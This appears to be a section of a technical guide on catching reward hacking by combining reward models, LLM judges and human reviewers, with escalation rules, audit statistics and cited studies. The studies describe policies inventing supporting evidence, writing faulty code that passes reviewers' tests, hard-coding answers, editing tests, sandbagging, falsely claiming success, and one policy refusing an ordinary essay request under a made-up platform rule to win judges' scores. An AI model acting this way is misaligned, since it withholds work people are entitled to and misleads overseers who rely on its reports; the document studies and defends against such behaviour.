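The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration set. Jung and colleagues tried a moderate shift by calibrating on the outputs of some models and testing on those of others, and the method still met its target in more than 90% of runs. But none of those models had been trained against the judge or a closely related one. Optimisation pushes outputs towards whatever the training evaluator overrates, and a held-out judge with the same weakness can be confidently wrong about those outputs.

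Li, Miao and colleagues tested JEV, an inexpensive grading model that returns probabilities and no text, and sent its uncertain verdicts to GPT-6 Astra instead of to a person. Among pairs where JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, it was wrong on 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one, and on 7.9% when the worse answer was more elaborate. If training teaches a policy to write more elaborate answers without adding substance, it will produce more of the comparisons on which JEV's confidence is least reliable.

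A judge's confidence can also be useless for choosing which cases to send to a human. On 200 general answers with no reference text, JEV agreed with the human labels only 53.5% of the time, although its confidence averaged 0.91, and that confidence predicted its errors no better than chance. GPT-5.4 did little better, with 56.0% agreement. No confidence threshold would have helped, so a team that grades this kind of writing may have to rely much more on people.

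The approach works well with current judges in easier conditions. A threshold of 0.9, fixed in advance, sent 31.5% of 1,610 new pairs to GPT-6 Astra, and these contained 85% of JEV's errors. But the right threshold varied widely. Staying within half a point of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy required sending that model no pairs on one benchmark and 90% of the pairs on another.

The team should therefore draw the calibration set from the checkpoint it plans to report. If it has already set a threshold on older outputs, it can label 200 fresh cases that clear the threshold and apply the same test, which allows at most 14 disagreements for a 10% limit. The conversion to a common scale, however, should stay fixed so that gaps remain comparable over time.

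### Weigh a review against a missed error

A limit on the error rate takes no account of what errors or reviews cost. If the team can estimate both, it can decide case by case. Let p be the chance that the automatic verdict is wrong, h the chance that a reviewer is wrong, M the cost of a missed error and R the cost of a review. A review reduces the expected cost of error from pM to hM, so it is worth paying for when

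p > h + R/M

If a review costs $4, a missed error costs $50 and reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, a case should go to a human when the automated verdict has more than a 13% chance of being wrong. The team can estimate that chance, p, for each group of cases from the calibration set. Suppose the reward model is wrong on 60% of the cases it approves and the judge rejects. Suppose also that when the two agree, their verdict is wrong on 15% of unconfident agreements and 4% of confident ones. The team should then review these disagreements and the unconfident agreements, and accept the confident agreements except those picked for the random audit. The rule does not apply to the audit because its purpose is to estimate p. M, the cost of a missed error, can also depend on the direction of the error. If approving a hacked output is worse than rejecting a good one, the team should set a lower threshold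 for reviewing approvals.

Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, applied a cost rule to content moderation. They trained a small model to predict whether a language model's decision was correct, using the probabilities behind the decision, the model's stated confidence and whether it had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. They then chose the threshold with the lowest cost on validation data. For GPT-4o-mini on a text dataset, this led to 148 human reviews at a reported cost of $38, compared with 331 reviews and $132 under the best simple measure of uncertainty.

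The saving is smaller than it looks, because the cost formula credits each caught error twice: it leaves out the error's cost and then also subtracts it. If each error and review counts once, the reported figures imply costs of about $219 for the simple measure, $123 for the new method and $127 for no review at all. The new method is still a real improvement over the simple measure, since both caught roughly 100 of the 150 errors and the new method needed fewer than half the reviews. But a review cost 64% as much as an error in this experiment, so most reviews cost more than they saved. A team should always include "no review" when it compares methods.

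### Ask another judge first

Before paying a person, a team could ask another automatic judge to settle a doubtful case. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *Stopping and Routing LLM Judge Panels*, give a rule for when this is worthwhile. They use a set of human-labelled cases to measure how well the current judges' combined verdicts predict the human label, then measure again with one more judge. The judge joins the panel only if

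reduction in squared error − λ × cost of the judge > τ

where λ converts cost into the same units as error and τ is the smallest gain worth having, 0.005 in most of the experiments. A judge that helps only on certain cases, such as unsafe requests, receives only those cases. The search stops when no remaining judge clears the threshold. The information used to direct a case must be available before the extra call, so a human label cannot serve.

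On LLMBar, a set of paired answers that includes deliberately misleading ones, the resulting plan called an average of 3.5 of seven judges. It was right 73.3% of the time, compared with 66.9% for a flat panel of all seven and 68.2% for the best single judge. On two other datasets, it stopped after one judge. Calling fewer judges sometimes increases error. On RewardBench, the plan had a squared error of 0.029, compared with 0.020 for a model trained to combine all seven judges' outputs.

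As with the choice of a held-out evaluator, different evidence is usually more useful than another general judge. JEV made 75 errors on the hardest benchmark that Li, Miao and colleagues used to test escalation. GPT-6 Astra made the same errors in 15 of those cases, so sending them to it could not correct them. The search stops when no single remaining judge is worth its cost on the labelled cases. The verdicts may still be wrong at that point, so unresolved conflicts should go to people.

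### Evidence that disagreement can be a poor guide

This approach assumes that disagreement points to errors, but in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) found a case where the two were only weakly related. They fine-tuned several reward models from one pretrained language model with 417 million parameters, giving each different starting weights in the final layer and a different sample of training data. They then used the reward models to choose which pairs of Reddit summaries people should label. From each random batch of 16 pairs, they picked the one on which the models' predictions varied most, until they had 4,096 labels. Reward models trained on these labels were no more accurate than ones trained on randomly chosen pairs.

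To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with ones from a model whose exact probabilities they knew, so they could measure the error on each pair and compare it with the ensemble's disagreement. The rank correlation between the two was 0.25 for a small ensemble. The highest was 0.36, with 42 models, which accounts for about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the models were too alike because they all started from the same pretrained model, which fits what Eisenstein and colleagues later found.

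This is strong evidence against using near-copies of one reward model to decide what people should review, but weaker evidence against comparing a reward model with a judge from another family. The majority verdict of Kohli's nine judges, most of them from different families, was right far more often when all nine agreed than when they split. Gleave and Irving also had a different goal. They wanted labels that would improve a reward model, and a pair can be useless for that even if the current verdict on it is wrong. They tested only summarisation, where choosing pairs at random may be hard to beat.

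A team should test whether disagreement helps find the reward model's errors, particularly if it ranks cases by the size of the gap. It can have people label two small samples of equal size, one chosen by the rule and one drawn at random from all cases. If reviewers overturn the reward model's verdict about equally often in both, the rule is no better than random selection at finding its errors, and the team would do better to review random cases.

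## Run the human review

The escalation rule produces a queue of cases for reviewers to read. Their verdicts override the automatic ones, so they should form their own opinions and have what they need to get the answer right.

### A blind first reading

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes a review system of this kind that Meta runs for AI agents that answer customers on behalf of businesses. An LLM judge and a human reviewer label each sampled conversation separately. If the labels match, they are final. If they differ, a stronger reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. Top annotators then audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them.

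The first reviewer doesn't see the judge's reasoning, because someone who has just read a fluent explanation of why the agent failed will tend to look for that failure, and their agreement with the judge may partly reflect its influence. The second reviewer does see the reasoning, because by the escalation stage the system has already recorded an independent label and the remaining task is to decide whether the first reviewer or the judge is right. The reasoning may cite a line in the price list that the first reviewer overlooked, or depend on a claim that the second reviewer can check and reject.

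*Audit Without Verification* (2026) shows how strongly an earlier accusation can influence a reviewer, though it tested LLM auditors instead of people. The auditor's instructions said that a defect might not exist and that reporting none was correct. After another agent raised a false alarm, the auditor still blamed someone in 62.6% of clean episodes, compared with only 40.4% of episodes with a real defect. People may resist a false accusation better than this, but hiding it from them is easy, so there is no reason to take the risk.

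At Meta, a person labels every sampled conversation. In the safeguard described here, people mostly read conflicts, which calls for a few changes:

1. **Prepare the case.** Show the prompt, the full output and any logs or sources. Hide both automatic verdicts, the checkpoint's name and the reason for choosing the case. Mix the random-audit cases into the same queue, or reviewers will know that every case is a conflict.
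2. **Get a first verdict.** The reviewer records a decision, a level of confidence and a reason.
3. **Escalate within the review.** Send the case to a stronger reviewer if the first one was unsure or contradicted the held-out judge. Add a random share of the remaining cases, because otherwise nobody would catch a reviewer and a judge making the same mistake.
4. **Settle it.** The stronger reviewer sees the earlier verdicts and the judge's reasoning, then decides.
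5. **Audit the settled cases.** An expert rereads a sample.

Step 3 uses the held-out judge as the trigger because a reward model learns from human preferences and may share human weaknesses. When a reviewer sides with the reward model against the judge, the same exploit may have misled both the reviewer and the reward model.

Meta's combined process did better than either part alone. In 82.1% of one agent's conversations, it correctly determined whether the customer's task was completed, compared with 75.6% for the judge and 67.9% for human reviewers. For another agent, the figures were 81.7%, 75.0% and 75.0%. Luo and Gao give no margins of error, and the results come from a working system, not a controlled trial.

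The judge had been in production for over a year when Luo and Gao first compared it with independently audited labels and found a problem that routine use had hidden. On failures that were the agent's own fault, its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was −0.022, no better than guessing. After repeated revisions, the difference rose to 0.550. Late in the record, the human reviewers' labels began to match the audited ones exactly, so Luo and Gao treat the reviewers' accuracy from then on as unmeasurable, not perfect. A team that sees such a change should check whether its auditors are still working independently.

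### Record why the output failed

People need more than a verdict to know what to fix. Luo and Gao's reviewers send each settled disagreement to one of three places, depending on whether the label, the guidelines or the judge caused it. Their categories also separate an agent's failures from cases where the business never supplied the necessary information, because different people have to fix them.

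A team looking for reward hacking could use a short list of reasons like this one:

| What the reviewer found | What to do next |
|---|---|
| The answer looks better than it is (padding, invented support, unearned confidence) | Record which evaluators accepted it, and look for the same feature in other outputs |
| The policy bypassed the task (fixed answers, edited tests) | Save the full log and check other runs of the same task |
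| The held-out judge missed or misread evidence | Correct the judge, then rescore every checkpoint with the new version |
| The guidelines don't settle the case | Revise them and relabel similar cases |
| The first reviewer made a mistake | Correct the label and tell the reviewer |

The definitions of these reasons can change the result more than the choice of judge does. In the EvilGenie benchmark, Gabor and colleagues separated outright hacks from "heuristic" solutions, which pass many tests without solving the problem in general. GPT-5 flagged 4.5% of Claude Sonnet 4's submissions as outright hacks, but 25.3% when heuristic solutions were included. If reviewers haven't agreed on whether heuristic solutions count as hacks, the rate they report will fall somewhere between the two.

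### What people found when they checked the judges

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on building prediction models from tables of data. In each of three tasks, the researchers planted a shortcut that raises the score on a public test set but is useless on a hidden one. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether each of 1,258 runs had exploited the shortcut, and they agreed on 93.6% of the runs.

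People then labelled 31 runs without seeing the judges' verdicts. After Prasad and colleagues removed the unclear cases, each judge matched the human label on 19 of the remaining 25. The two judges agreed on 23 cases, and their shared verdict matched the human label on 18 (78%). If the human labels are right, both judges were wrong on the other five.

Prasad and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases, so the judges' shared verdicts are probably more than 78% accurate on ordinary runs. Even if the 23 cases had been a random draw, the margin of error would put the accuracy anywhere from about 58% to 90%. The judges' 93.6% agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because both saw each run's score on the hidden test set and could have misread that strong clue in the same way.

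On the task with no real pattern to learn, agreement fell to 86.4%. One judge called 11.7% of those runs hacks and the other 21.0%, because they differed on how much of a lucky score to attribute to chance. The definition of a hack doesn't specify this, so reviewers could not resolve the disagreement by reading more carefully.

EvilGenie has the opposite sampling problem. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 programming problems, and a person reviewed every submission that any of the benchmark's automatic checks flagged, 27 in total. The researchers spot-checked some of the other submissions and assumed the rest contained no reward hacking.

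These reviews are informative about false alarms. Of 14 submissions that passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one, seven were hacks and three were heuristics. The other four were honest attempts that ran too slowly or missed an unusual case. The reviews are much less informative about missed hacks. GPT-5 missed 2 of the 12 confirmed cases among 308 submissions from two agents, but a hack that escaped every check would not appear in that count. Three such hacks would double the miss rate, from 2 in 12 to 5 in 15.

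Accuracy on conflicts can also differ from accuracy on all cases. When two evaluators choose between two answers with no ties, exactly one evaluator is right in each conflict, so their accuracy rates on conflicts add up to 100%. A judge that is right on 60% of conflicts is more accurate there than the reward model, which is right on 40%, but the judge may be right on 95% of all cases.

### How many alerts are false

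When hacking is rare, most alerts will be false even if the judge is very good. Suppose a policy hacks in 1% of 10,000 runs, and the judge flags 98% of hacks and 5% of clean runs. It flags 98 of the 100 hacks and 495 of the 9,900 clean runs, so only about one alert in six is real. At ten minutes each, the 593 reviews take about 99 hours, including about 82 hours reviewing false alarms.

The table keeps the same judge and changes only how often the policy hacks.

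| Runs with hacking | Hacks flagged per 10,000 runs | False alarms | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 78 | 496 | 14% |
| 1% | 98 | 495 | 17% |
| 2% | 196 | 490 | 29% |
| 8% | 784 | 460 | 63% |
| 62.8% | 6,154 | 186 | 97% |

The lowest rate (GPT-6.2 Astra) and the highest (Gemini 3.8 Flash) are Faisal's figures from Gray Swan's tests, which are designed to tempt agents. The rate in ordinary use may be closer to the roughly 2% that Transluce found in real coding sessions. As policies improve, a larger share of the reviewers' work will be clearing innocent outputs.

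In November 2026, OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reported that AI auditors caught about 98% of reward hacking but raised 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. With a 5% false-alarm rate, that ratio would mean about 3% of runs involved hacking.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026), the study behind the article, reran an experiment by METR (2025), which had assembled 10,919 agent transcripts and had people review 2,690 of them. With the false-alarm rate fixed at 5%, METR's best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. The rerun used newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 4.8. The strongest caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. Hall and Thompson concluded that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common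 misbehaviour is, but not a feasible way to catch nearly every case.

The detection rates may be lower on new data, because METR found many of its hacks by searching for suspicious scores and telltale words, which probably favours obvious ones. METR also warns that the proportion of bad runs in the collection does not indicate how common they are elsewhere. Hall and Thompson also found that Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to grade the logs. A pipeline should record a refusal as a missing verdict, not as a pass.

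Gabor and colleagues cite figures from METR's evaluation of GPT-5 that illustrate the review workload. METR found 18 hacks in 789 runs. Its judge missed 16.7% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 4.6% of the clean runs, so it caught 15 hacks and raised about 35 false alarms.

A team can cut the review load by lowering the judge's false-alarm rate. In the 1% example, half of the alerts would be real if that rate fell from 5% to 1%. Ranking the cases better also helps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claim to have finished a task when they haven't. Its trained detectors found four to eight times as many such cases as the best LLM judge for the same amount of human review.

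Another option is to run a second automatic check on the 593 alerts. If it had the same error rates as the first and its mistakes were independent, it would keep 96 of the hacks and only 25 of the false alarms. Real judges share errors, so the second check would remove fewer alerts in practice, and it could remove none if the second judge saw the first one's verdict.

If the team only wants to know how common hacking is, it can review a random sample of the alerts. It could read 150 of the 593 and estimate how many of all the alerts are real hacks to within about 30. This estimate excludes hacks that the judge never flagged.

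Reviewers' mistakes also matter more when hacks are rare. Suppose reviewers are right 90% of the time on both hacks and clean runs. They would confirm 88 of the 98 real hacks, but also about 50 of the 495 false alarms, so more than a third of the confirmed hacks would be clean runs. Each confirmed hack is therefore worth a second reading before it goes into a report.

### When the output misleads the reviewer

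Training can make outputs more convincing without making them more correct, which would weaken both human and automatic review. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which usually uses a reward model to score outputs in place of people.

The study tested reviewers on two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and reviewers had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and reviewers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Reviewers judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

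| Task and training reward | Reviewer error before RLHF | Reviewer error after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Reviewers' approval rate rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after the models were trained, although the outputs were barely more correct. On questions, the reviewers' false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs they accepted, rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with the first reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the second. On programming, it rose by 18.3 points. The trained models had learned to invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the tests reviewers were likely to try.

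Later work has put the cause in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result, by making the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They found no evidence for the original claim when they corrected and reran one of the experiments, but they tested only that setting, so they have not ruled out the effect. The original study is now weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people.

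The criticism is about the training, so the reviewers' mistakes before RLHF still deserve attention. With only two answers to choose from, reviewers were wrong more than 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which take roughly 15 minutes to read, but reviewers had three minutes. For programs, they typically wrote two or three simple tests and avoided large or complicated inputs. A team that runs its reviews like this will get unreliable verdicts even if the policy hasn't learned to mislead anyone.

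### When to record no verdict

Sometimes reviewers disagree because more than one verdict is reasonable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examined human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages, the short notes programmers attach to code changes. For every criterion, raters fell short of strong agreement on more than a third of the items. When six people rated how well a commit message described a change on a scale from 0 to 4, they all gave the same score on only 8.5% of messages. On nearly half, their scores were at least two points apart. He, Shan and colleagues argue that for subjective criteria like these, a single true rating may not exist.

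A judge can seem more consistent than the reviewers on such cases because of how the team chose them, so apparent consistency is a weak reason to let the judge settle them. If the team picks items because certain reviewers disagreed on them, those reviewers will necessarily have low agreement on those items, while a rater who took no part in the selection is not affected in this way. He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place on contested code summaries, and that rater showed the same apparent advantage.

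It makes sense to record no verdict in these situations:

- Two qualified reviewers with the same evidence and enough time reach different conclusions, and neither can find a mistake in the other's reasons. Keep both ratings and mark the case as contested.
- The evidence needed to decide is missing, for example because a log is incomplete.
- The task itself is faulty. Nine of EvilGenie's 154 problems had tests that rejected valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote fixed answers into its code on 44.4% of these and on 0.7% of the rest. On some of the nine, an honest solution had almost no chance of passing.

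A reviewer who runs out of time should get more time, not mark the case as undecidable. If two answers are equally good, the reviewer should mark a tie, which counts as a verdict. Cases without a verdict should stay in the results under their own heading, because dropping them would hide the fact that a policy had become harder to judge.

### Give reviewers better means of checking

Better tools could prevent many of these mistakes. Wen and colleagues' reviewers could run the programs but had to write their own tests, while the benchmark had an average of 34 per problem, including many that a hurried person would not think of. Reviewers should get a prepared test suite, and a calculator or search tool where the answer depends on calculations or facts.

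For agents, the most useful reference is often a record of what happened. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* describes an airline agent that announced a $686 refund when the database contained no such transaction. Reviewers couldn't discover this from the agent's message alone, but they could look up the booking in seconds. False claims of success were also much rarer where an independent process could verify the agent's actions (3%, against 44% to 52% elsewhere). Luo and Gao keep the business facts that judges rely on in a single versioned store. If reviewers use the same version as the judges, the two can't disagree because they consulted different price lists.

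Reviewers need the log as well as the final output. For all 41 hacks that both judges identified in BaitBench's no-signal task, the evidence was in the steps the agent took and was not directly visible in its finished code. The steps the judges cited typically spanned about half of the interaction. Pointing a reviewer to those steps would save time but would also reveal that the judges suspected a hack, so only the second reviewer should be given them.

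More time and more readers probably help too. The correct answers in Wen and colleagues' question task came from three to five people working without a time limit. Those people did not have to read a model's argument for the wrong answer, so the comparison isn't controlled, but the study's three-minute limit was clearly too short. The team can time a few careful reviews first and use those times to set its own limits.

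Cases that need knowledge no tool supplies, such as whether a drug dose is safe, should go straight to a specialist, because a second generalist may only repeat the first one's guess. Luo and Gao slip cases with known answers into reviewers' queues without telling them, to find out who is reliable on what, and fortnightly tests have led to more than 70 reassignments. After investigating sudden drops in quality, they raised reviewers' detection of failed conversations on one product from 58% to 80%. A team can test its own reviewers with a few dozen expert-labelled cases, provided these include polished wrong answers from a late checkpoint as well as easy cases.

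## Check the cases on which the evaluators agree

Reviewers spend most of their time on prompts where the reward model and the judge disagree, but the two agree when they make the same mistake. For checkpoints A and B, any shared mistakes would occur on the 700 prompts where they agree.

### Why the scores cannot reveal a shared error

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split each judge's score into parts. In a slightly simplified form, the score that judge j gives an output is

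score = q + c + uⱼ

where q is the output's quality, c is the error that all the judges share on it, and uⱼ is the error specific to judge j. If every judge adds a point for tidy headers, that point is part of c. If only one judge marks down jokes, the lost points are part of that judge's u.

Suppose a team averages J judges whose specific errors are equally large and unrelated. Then

error variance of the average = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

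average disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

where disagreement is the mean squared distance between the judges' scores and their average. Adding judges shrinks only the specific part of the error, and disagreement measures only that part. For five judges with a specific error variance of 1, the formulas give:

| Variance of the shared error | Error variance of the average | Average disagreement |
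|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 4.2 | 0.8 |

The variance of the average's error is 21 times as large in the last row as in the first, but the judges disagree by the same amount in both rows.

A better statistic would not solve this. Take any amount h, add it to the quality and subtract it from the shared error:

(q + h) + (c − h) + uⱼ = q + c + uⱼ

Two judges might give an answer 8 and 7 because its quality is 7.5 and each judge is off by half a point. They would give the same scores if its quality were 4.5 and they overrated it by 3.5 and 2.5 points. Any average, gap or correlation calculated from the scores would also be the same in both cases, so it can't be used to tell which explanation is right.

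Assuming that the judges' errors cancel out over many outputs does not help, because h can differ between outputs. It could be +1 for short answers and −1 for an equal number of long ones. The same scores could then mean either that long answers are better or that the judges overrate length. To tell which, a team needs evidence from outside the panel or an assumption about how the errors behave. It needs the same to determine ρ, the error correlation that would let it calculate an overstatement from the gap between two judges.

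Averaging still reduces errors specific to individual reward models. Afrin and Shihab had five small reward models choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The five-model average picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than a single model typically did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). It also overstated the quality of its choices less, and no weighting rule clearly chose better answers than the plain average. However, the average picked a correct answer on only 10% of the problems, although about 37% had one among the 32. The model writing the answers was tiny and got only 3% right, so the figures may not carry over to strong policies.

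Afrin and Shihab also derived a certificate, an upper limit that holds with a set probability on how far the chosen output's score exceeds its quality. On the maths problems the certificate was valid but uninformative, because every limit was as large as the range of possible scores. They had only 80 pairs of outputs to estimate from, so the allowance for sampling error was about 0.61, while the error variance was about 0.02. They estimate that a useful limit would have required around 100,000 pairs.

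### Exploits that fool several judges

Training against one judge can produce outputs that fool others. Liu and colleagues trained a model based on Llama-3.1-8B with a small judge that reasoned before scoring, and the model learned to refuse ordinary requests. When a user asked for an essay about good habits, it replied that platform policy did not allow it to write essays. It then added a line that made the response look finished, praised its own refusal and made up a rule that banned exactly this request. The researchers read 100 of its outputs and found the same strategy in all of them. The larger judge gpt-oss-120b gave these outputs high scores, even after the researchers rewrote its instructions to target the trick.

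The same trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. As the judge in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark, GPT-4.1 gave the policy 89.6% on creative writing, above Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and just below o3 (92.4%). The policy scored lower on the benchmark's hard prompts, at 39.1%. Another policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. One of its tricks was to add requirements to the user's request that its own answer already met. A team that used GPT-4.1 as its held-out judge would have seen GPT-4.1's scores rise along with the training judge's and concluded that training was going well.

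The exploit did not always transfer. Policies built on two other base models did worse on Arena-Hard. The training judge had also learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and when Liu and colleagues trained judges without that reasoning, the policies trained against those judges scored highly only with them. A team should therefore avoid a held-out judge whose output helped train the training judge.

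Shared errors are easier to count when the right answer is known. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had Qwen3-4B answer school maths problems, judge its own answers without a reference and train on its verdicts. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at about 20%. Zhou then gave the answers to other judges. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted.

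| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the training judge) | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 44% | 55% |

These figures come from one run. Over three runs, the share that all three judges accepted after training averaged 65%.

The correlation between the judges' errors explains only part of this. All three judges accepted the same 581 wrong answers, while three independent judges with the same error rates would have unanimously accepted about 497. Most of the unanimous errors occurred because each judge accepted a large share of the wrong answers, and training against one judge had raised that share for all three.

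Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by stopping the policy from writing out its reasoning. When the policy could write out its reasoning, it got 76% to 88% of the problems right, and the gap between the judge's acceptance rate and true accuracy was only 9 to 13 points. The gap cannot exceed the share of wrong answers, so this kind of inflation is most dangerous on tasks the policy usually fails.

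Wang found less transfer when a Llama judge re-marked wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges of three sizes. Answers that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly raised the Llama judge's false-positive rate, and in one case the rate fell. For the two larger Qwen judges, the rise was between 7% and 36% of the maximum possible, and some of that rise came from correct answers that the answer checker had misread. How far an exploit transfers appears to depend on the judges, so a team would need to test its own pair to know.

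Kohli's panel showed that judges share errors even on ordinary outputs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* reports the same pattern in cases where the grading model JEV was most confident but disagreed with the human label. The LLM judges gave the same wrong verdict 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% expected from independent errors. For a second model of the same type, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of this agreement may reflect conventions that the human raters followed but the rubrics didn't state.

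*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examined six science questions that a whole panel of models appeared to get wrong in the same way, to find out where such errors come from. In two cases, the panel was right and the automatic marking was wrong. The other four errors came from conventions or assumptions that the models shared. In one, the models all named the right molecule but left out the same details of its three-dimensional structure. Models from different companies can learn the same textbook habits, which may help explain why their errors overlap.

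### More consensus does not mean more accuracy

When judges often disagree, a team may want to clarify the rubric until they agree. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested this with five judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They had a language model rewrite the clauses on which the judges disagreed most, without using any human labels.

On news summaries, agreement among the judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Their correlation with expert ratings did not detectably change (−0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). Rewriting the same number of less contested clauses barely changed agreement among the judges and gave a slightly higher correlation with the experts, though that difference could be chance. On medical conversations and chat dialogues, the rewriting had no clear effect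 on either kind of agreement.

Han and Kim's explanation is that the rewriting model has no information about which reading of an unclear clause the human raters intended, so it picks one, which the judges then apply consistently. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find the unclear clauses, and human labels or the original annotation instructions to settle what they mean. If a team running the safeguard rewrites the clauses without human input, the result could be worse than no rewrite, because fewer cases would go to reviewers and the verdicts would be no more accurate.

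The judges may also agree on a standard that people don't share. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* compared 42 judges with human raters on material in eight Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Most of that gap closed on the one rubric with a verifiable answer.

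### Audit the agreements at random

The protocol includes a random audit because comparing scores doesn't reveal errors that the evaluators share. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors that give in to students' mistakes, used almost exactly this protocol. Two LLM judges marked each tutor's response as sycophantic or acceptable. The researchers reviewed all 530 cases on which the judges disagreed and 100 randomly chosen cases on which they agreed.

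The reviewers overturned 10 of the 100 agreed verdicts, each time because both judges had accepted a sycophantic response. The 95% interval for the error rate among all agreed cases is about 5% to 18%. The reviewers also found sycophancy in 520 of the 530 disagreements, so they nearly always overruled the more lenient judge. Both results suggest the judges were too lenient, although unusually strict reviewers would have produced the same pattern. Without the audit, the study would have had no estimate of how many agreed verdicts were wrong.

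An audit that finds nothing is also informative, but less than it may seem. If a share p of the agreed verdicts are wrong, the chance that n random cases include no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that the audit cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With 100 cases and no errors, the true error rate could still be about 3%.

| Agreed cases audited, no errors found | Error rate still possible | Chance of finding any error if 1% are wrong |
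|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 33% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 63% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 95% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 99.8% |

For checkpoints A and B, if an audit of 100 agreements found no errors, up to about 20 of the 700 verdicts could still be wrong. If all 20 wrongly favoured B, its share of wins would be two percentage points too high. That hardly matters if B is far ahead, but it could change the result of a close comparison. The team should therefore base the size of the audit on the difference it needs to detect.

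*We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, reports a check that was too small in this way. Another model rechecked 40 verdicts and confirmed all of them, but 40 cases could only rule out error rates above about 7%, and the study needed to rule out rates of around 0.5%. Because a model did the rechecking, the authors count the result as agreement between models, not verification. The sample also lacked some kinds of verdict.

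To avoid such gaps, the team can sample each type of agreement separately. A hack that fools both evaluators will be among the outputs that both approve, so the team should sample more of those. For checkpoints A and B, the team might audit 100 of the 480 prompts on which both evaluators chose B and 50 of the 220 on which both chose A. Each sample must be random. Reviewers may also check outputs that seem suspicious, but they should leave these out of the error rate because they are likely to be worse than average.

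The calculation is correct only if reviewers catch every error in the cases they check. If they catch only 80%, a clean audit of 100 cases rules out error rates above 3.7%, not 3%. Mixing test cases with known answers into the queue gives a rough estimate of the share they catch, but it can't reveal mistakes that the experts who labelled those cases would also make.

Finding one error in 100 outputs raises the upper limit on the error rate to only 4.7%, but that error may reveal a pattern, such as an invented source or a claim that the answer has already been checked. Reviewers can then search for the same pattern in the other outputs on which the evaluators agree.

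### Use evidence that is not another opinion

An audit estimates how often the evaluators are wrong together, but it covers only a small share of the cases on which they agree. Some tasks have an *anchor*, which is a measure of quality from outside the panel, such as a hidden test or a reference answer. The team can use it to check every case. For other tasks, the team can wait for a later outcome, such as whether a customer came back with the same problem.

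Zhou's code experiment used hidden tests as an anchor. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. Picking the program it rated highest, instead of one at random, raised the share that passed the hidden tests only from 27% to 29%. The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the pass rate grew from 20 percentage points to 59, so without the tests the selection would have looked like a large improvement.

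If no reference answer exists, the judge can sometimes partly make up for this by solving the problem itself. In Zhou's maths experiment, Qwen3-4B accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when its instructions told it to recompute the solution and reject if unsure. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, even though the policy's answer was visible throughout. A judge that reaches its own answer independently and accepts only an exact match can pass a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these problems, so it could have accepted at most about 7% of the wrong answers.

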